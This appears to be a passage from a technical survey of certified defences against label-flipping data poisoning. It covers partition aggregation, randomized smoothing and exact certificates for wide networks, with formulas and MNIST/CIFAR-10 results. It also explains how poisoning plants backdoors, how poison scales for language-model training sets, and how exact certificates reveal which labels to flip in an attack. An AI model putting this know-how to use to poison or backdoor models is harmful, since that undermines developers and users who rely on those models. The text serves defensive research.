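A learner needs to tell apart any two possible worlds in which the right answer differs. Suppose two worlds differ only in a rare kind of mushroom, which makes up 1% of the examples and is edible in one world and poisonous in the other. A learner has to see about 100 clean examples to have a good chance of meeting one such mushroom. But an attacker who relabels that 1% makes data from the first world look exactly like data from the second, and no learner can then tell which world it is in. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the rarer the difference between two worlds, the more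 clean data a learner needs and the less poisoned data an attacker needs.

They prove the conjecture itself in three settings:

- There are $k$ classes, each with a single possible input, as if a perfect feature extractor had merged all the images of a class. Here $n$ is of order $k$, and poisoning a share of order $1/k$ defeats any defence.
- There are $m$ unrelated inputs, so the learner can only memorise each one's label. The two quantities are of order $m$ and $1/m$.
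- The inputs of each class form a round, bell-shaped cloud. The closer the input is to being equally far from the two nearest class centres, the more clean examples it takes to classify it and the less poison it takes to change the answer.

The proofs exclude learners that ignore the data or favour certain labels in advance. They also allow the attacker to insert and remove examples. In the memorisation setting, label flips are enough, because an attacker can give every copy of one input a random label, which leaves the learner no information about the correct one. In the third setting, the attacker moves the inputs of a whole class, which label flips can't do. A defence might therefore tolerate more flips than the conjecture suggests.

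The conjecture also concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that this focus may exaggerate the danger of availability attacks, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change another.

The conjecture is compatible with the result with 250 documents because it concerns how much poisoning the best defence can withstand, while Souly and colleagues tested training without any defence, which can fail with far less. Wang and colleagues also cite a similar theoretical result by Gao and colleagues, that a defence exists if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. In theory, then, a large dataset can protect a model from a fixed number of flips, but only if the developer uses a training method that takes advantage of the dataset's size.

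### Guarantees from a vote

Partition aggregation is one way to guarantee a limit on the damage from wrong labels. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each label belongs to only one group, so flipping it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "truck" over "deer". Nineteen flips can move at most 19 votes, which leaves 51 to 49, so the answer is still "truck". The twentieth could produce a tie. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the certificate is

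$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours the runner-up and 0 if it favours the winner. The brackets mean rounding down. The proof holds for any kind of model and any choice of flips, including flips by an attacker who knows the defence.

The developer must assign examples to groups without looking at their labels. Otherwise a flip could move an example between groups and change two votes. Training must also be repeatable, so the developer fixes the random seeds and the order of the examples. Since the attacker can't touch the inputs, each model can learn from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own group. With this approach, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 label flips, but against only nine inserted or deleted examples, where the inputs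 can't be trusted.

The developer can compute the certificate from labels that may already be poisoned. If the vote is 70 to 30 and the attacker flipped at most 19 labels, the original labels would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that the flips didn't change it. The same reasoning applies to backdoors. In one earlier experiment, 45 flips planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10, but with voting, 45 flips can change at most 45 votes on an image with the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data.

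Splitting the data leaves each model with less to learn from. With 1,000 groups, each model on CIFAR-10 gets only 50 labels, about five per class, and even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a prediction against more than 500 flips. Models that can learn from fewer examples allow more groups. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of flips they could certify against on CIFAR-10, at similar accuracy, by training on more heavily altered copies of the images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) instead uses each example to train several models, assigned by a fixed pattern.

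If each group keeps the same size, a dataset ten times larger gives ten times as many votes. The certified number of flips then grows in proportion to the dataset, as the lethal dose conjecture allows, and a fixed number of flips becomes less of a threat. For language models, this can take a lot of compute. The largest training set in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 260 billion tokens and the smallest had 6 billion. Splitting the largest into parts the size of the smallest would mean training 43 models, whose vote could never guarantee safety against more than 21 poisoned documents.

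### Guarantees from added noise

A developer can also protect a model by adding random label noise. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, imagine training a two-class model many times. Before each run, every label flips with probability $q$, and the final answer is the one that most runs give. If the noise is heavy, a few flips by the attacker hardly change the range of datasets that training might see. When a share $p$ of the runs agrees on the answer, it can't change as long as the attacker flips no more than

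$$r = \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

labels. If 99% of runs agree, this guarantees four flips at $q = 0.3$ and 19 at $q = 0.4$. But more noise makes it harder for the runs to agree, and at $q = 0.5$ the labels contain no information at all.

Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier with squared loss on features from a network that learned without these labels. Each prediction is then a weighted sum of the labels, so they can calculate a bound on $p$ directly instead of training thousands of models. The guarantee is therefore certain and doesn't rest on a random sample of runs. It also holds if the features are poor, although the certified numbers will then be small.

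On MNIST's ones and sevens, the smoothed classifier reached 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 99.1% without the defence. On an ImageNet task of telling dogs from fish, it had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could push an undefended classifier's accuracy below 1%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the attacker provably can't change the model's answer within the budget.

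Clean accuracy falls much more when the task includes all ten digits. According to Levine and Feizi, smoothing achieved less than 60% clean accuracy on MNIST, while their own method achieved more than 93%. Ordinary convolutional networks reach about 99%, so even the better method loses around six points.

### Exact answers for very wide networks

Partition aggregation assumes the worst about every model in the vote, namely that one flip is enough to change its answer. A tighter guarantee has to look inside the model. The neural tangent kernel makes this possible for very wide networks. It measures how similarly two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ depend on the network's parameters:

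$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle\big],$$

where the average is over random starting parameters. As the layers become infinitely wide, training the network with a hinge loss and a penalty on large weights becomes equivalent to training an SVM that uses $Q$ to compare inputs. This turns the network into a convex learner, for which the attacker's bilevel problem has a usable mathematical form.

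*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* uses this to calculate whether any set of $r$ label flips can change a prediction. It also provides a collective certificate for the whole test set, which assumes the attacker must use the same flips for every test input, whereas separate certificates allow different flips for each. This is closer to the situation of an availability attacker. The calculation is NP-hard and only practical for a few hundred labelled examples.

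Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, made it fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set the SVM's constant $C$ so low that every training point has the maximum influence, whatever its label. The prediction for a test input $t$ then depends only on the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,Q_{ti},$$

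which is a vote of all the training labels, weighted by similarity to $t$. As with frozen features, the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and −3, which add up to 12. Flipping the first label lowers the sum to 2, and flipping the second lowers it to −6. One flip is therefore always safe and two are enough, so the certificate is exactly one.

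The same calculation improves partition aggregation. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, and changing the vote of any of the seven takes at least 60 label flips in that model's group. The attacker has to change at least two votes, so 119 flips cannot change the result. The older argument guarantees this for only one flip. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate which combination of votes takes the fewest flips to change. In tasks with several classes, they get upper and lower limits on that number, which nearly always agree.

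The table shows how many label flips a typical prediction can provably withstand. For the first two methods, predictions on at least half of the test images withstand the number shown, except that with smoothing on MNIST, fewer than half withstand 200 flips. For the third method, the number is the median among correctly classified images.

| Method | Dataset and number of labels | Certified flips | Share of labels |
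|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | MNIST, 60,000 | under 200 | under 0.33% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 175 | 0.35% |
| Partition aggregation | MNIST, 60,000 | over 600 | 1.0% |
| Partition aggregation | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | over 300 | 0.6% |
| Partition aggregation | German traffic signs, about 43,000 | 176 | 0.4% |
| Wide networks, 12 groups | MNIST, 60,000 | 356 | 0.59% |
| Wide networks, 10 groups | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 219 | 0.44% |

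The newest method does better when the models being compared are the same. With wide networks on CIFAR-10, ten groups gave 219 flips and 1,000 groups gave 173. On MNIST, 12 groups gave 356 flips and 1,200 groups gave 82. Levine and Feizi's figures are higher than the newest method's, but they come from different models that learn from unlabelled images.

Splitting the data may even reduce robustness. A single wide network trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. On ones and sevens from MNIST, a single model still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had none. The low value of $C$ reduces clean accuracy somewhat, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the networks remained competitive.

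### When a certificate runs out

If partition aggregation certifies a prediction against 19 label flips but not 20, that doesn't prove that 20 flips would change the prediction. It might survive hundreds more, because most models don't change their answer when a single label is flipped.

An exact certificate can also be used to plan an attack. If it guarantees a prediction against at most 219 flips, some set of 220 flips changes that prediction, and the calculation identifies which labels to flip. For about half of the CIFAR-10 images that the ten wide networks classified correctly, an attacker could therefore change the prediction by flipping less than half a percent of the labels. Each image may need a different set of flips, so 220 flips would not necessarily halve overall accuracy.

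Such an attack is less certain to work on an ordinary network, because the network and SVM match exactly only at infinite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on the difference that shrinks in proportion to $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the number of units in the network's narrowest layer. Increasing $w$ from a thousand to a million reduces the bound only about sixteenfold, and without the constant in front, nobody can say how wide a network must be for the difference to be small enough.

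The kernel also stays fixed during training, so the theory describes a network that never learns new features from its labels. Ordinary networks do, and FLIP seems to depend on features that appear within the first epoch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the wide network had one linear hidden layer and received features from a network trained without labels. The result therefore applies more to training a last layer on frozen features than to training a ResNet from scratch.

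For networks of ordinary width, one alternative computes the range of values each parameter could take during training if an attacker flipped up to $r$ labels. These ranges widen with each step and soon become too loose to guarantee anything, especially with many classes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested it on a single linear layer trained for two epochs, where it certified far less than their own method. A developer who wants a guarantee for a deep network as trained in practice still has to split the labels, train a network on each part and take a vote.
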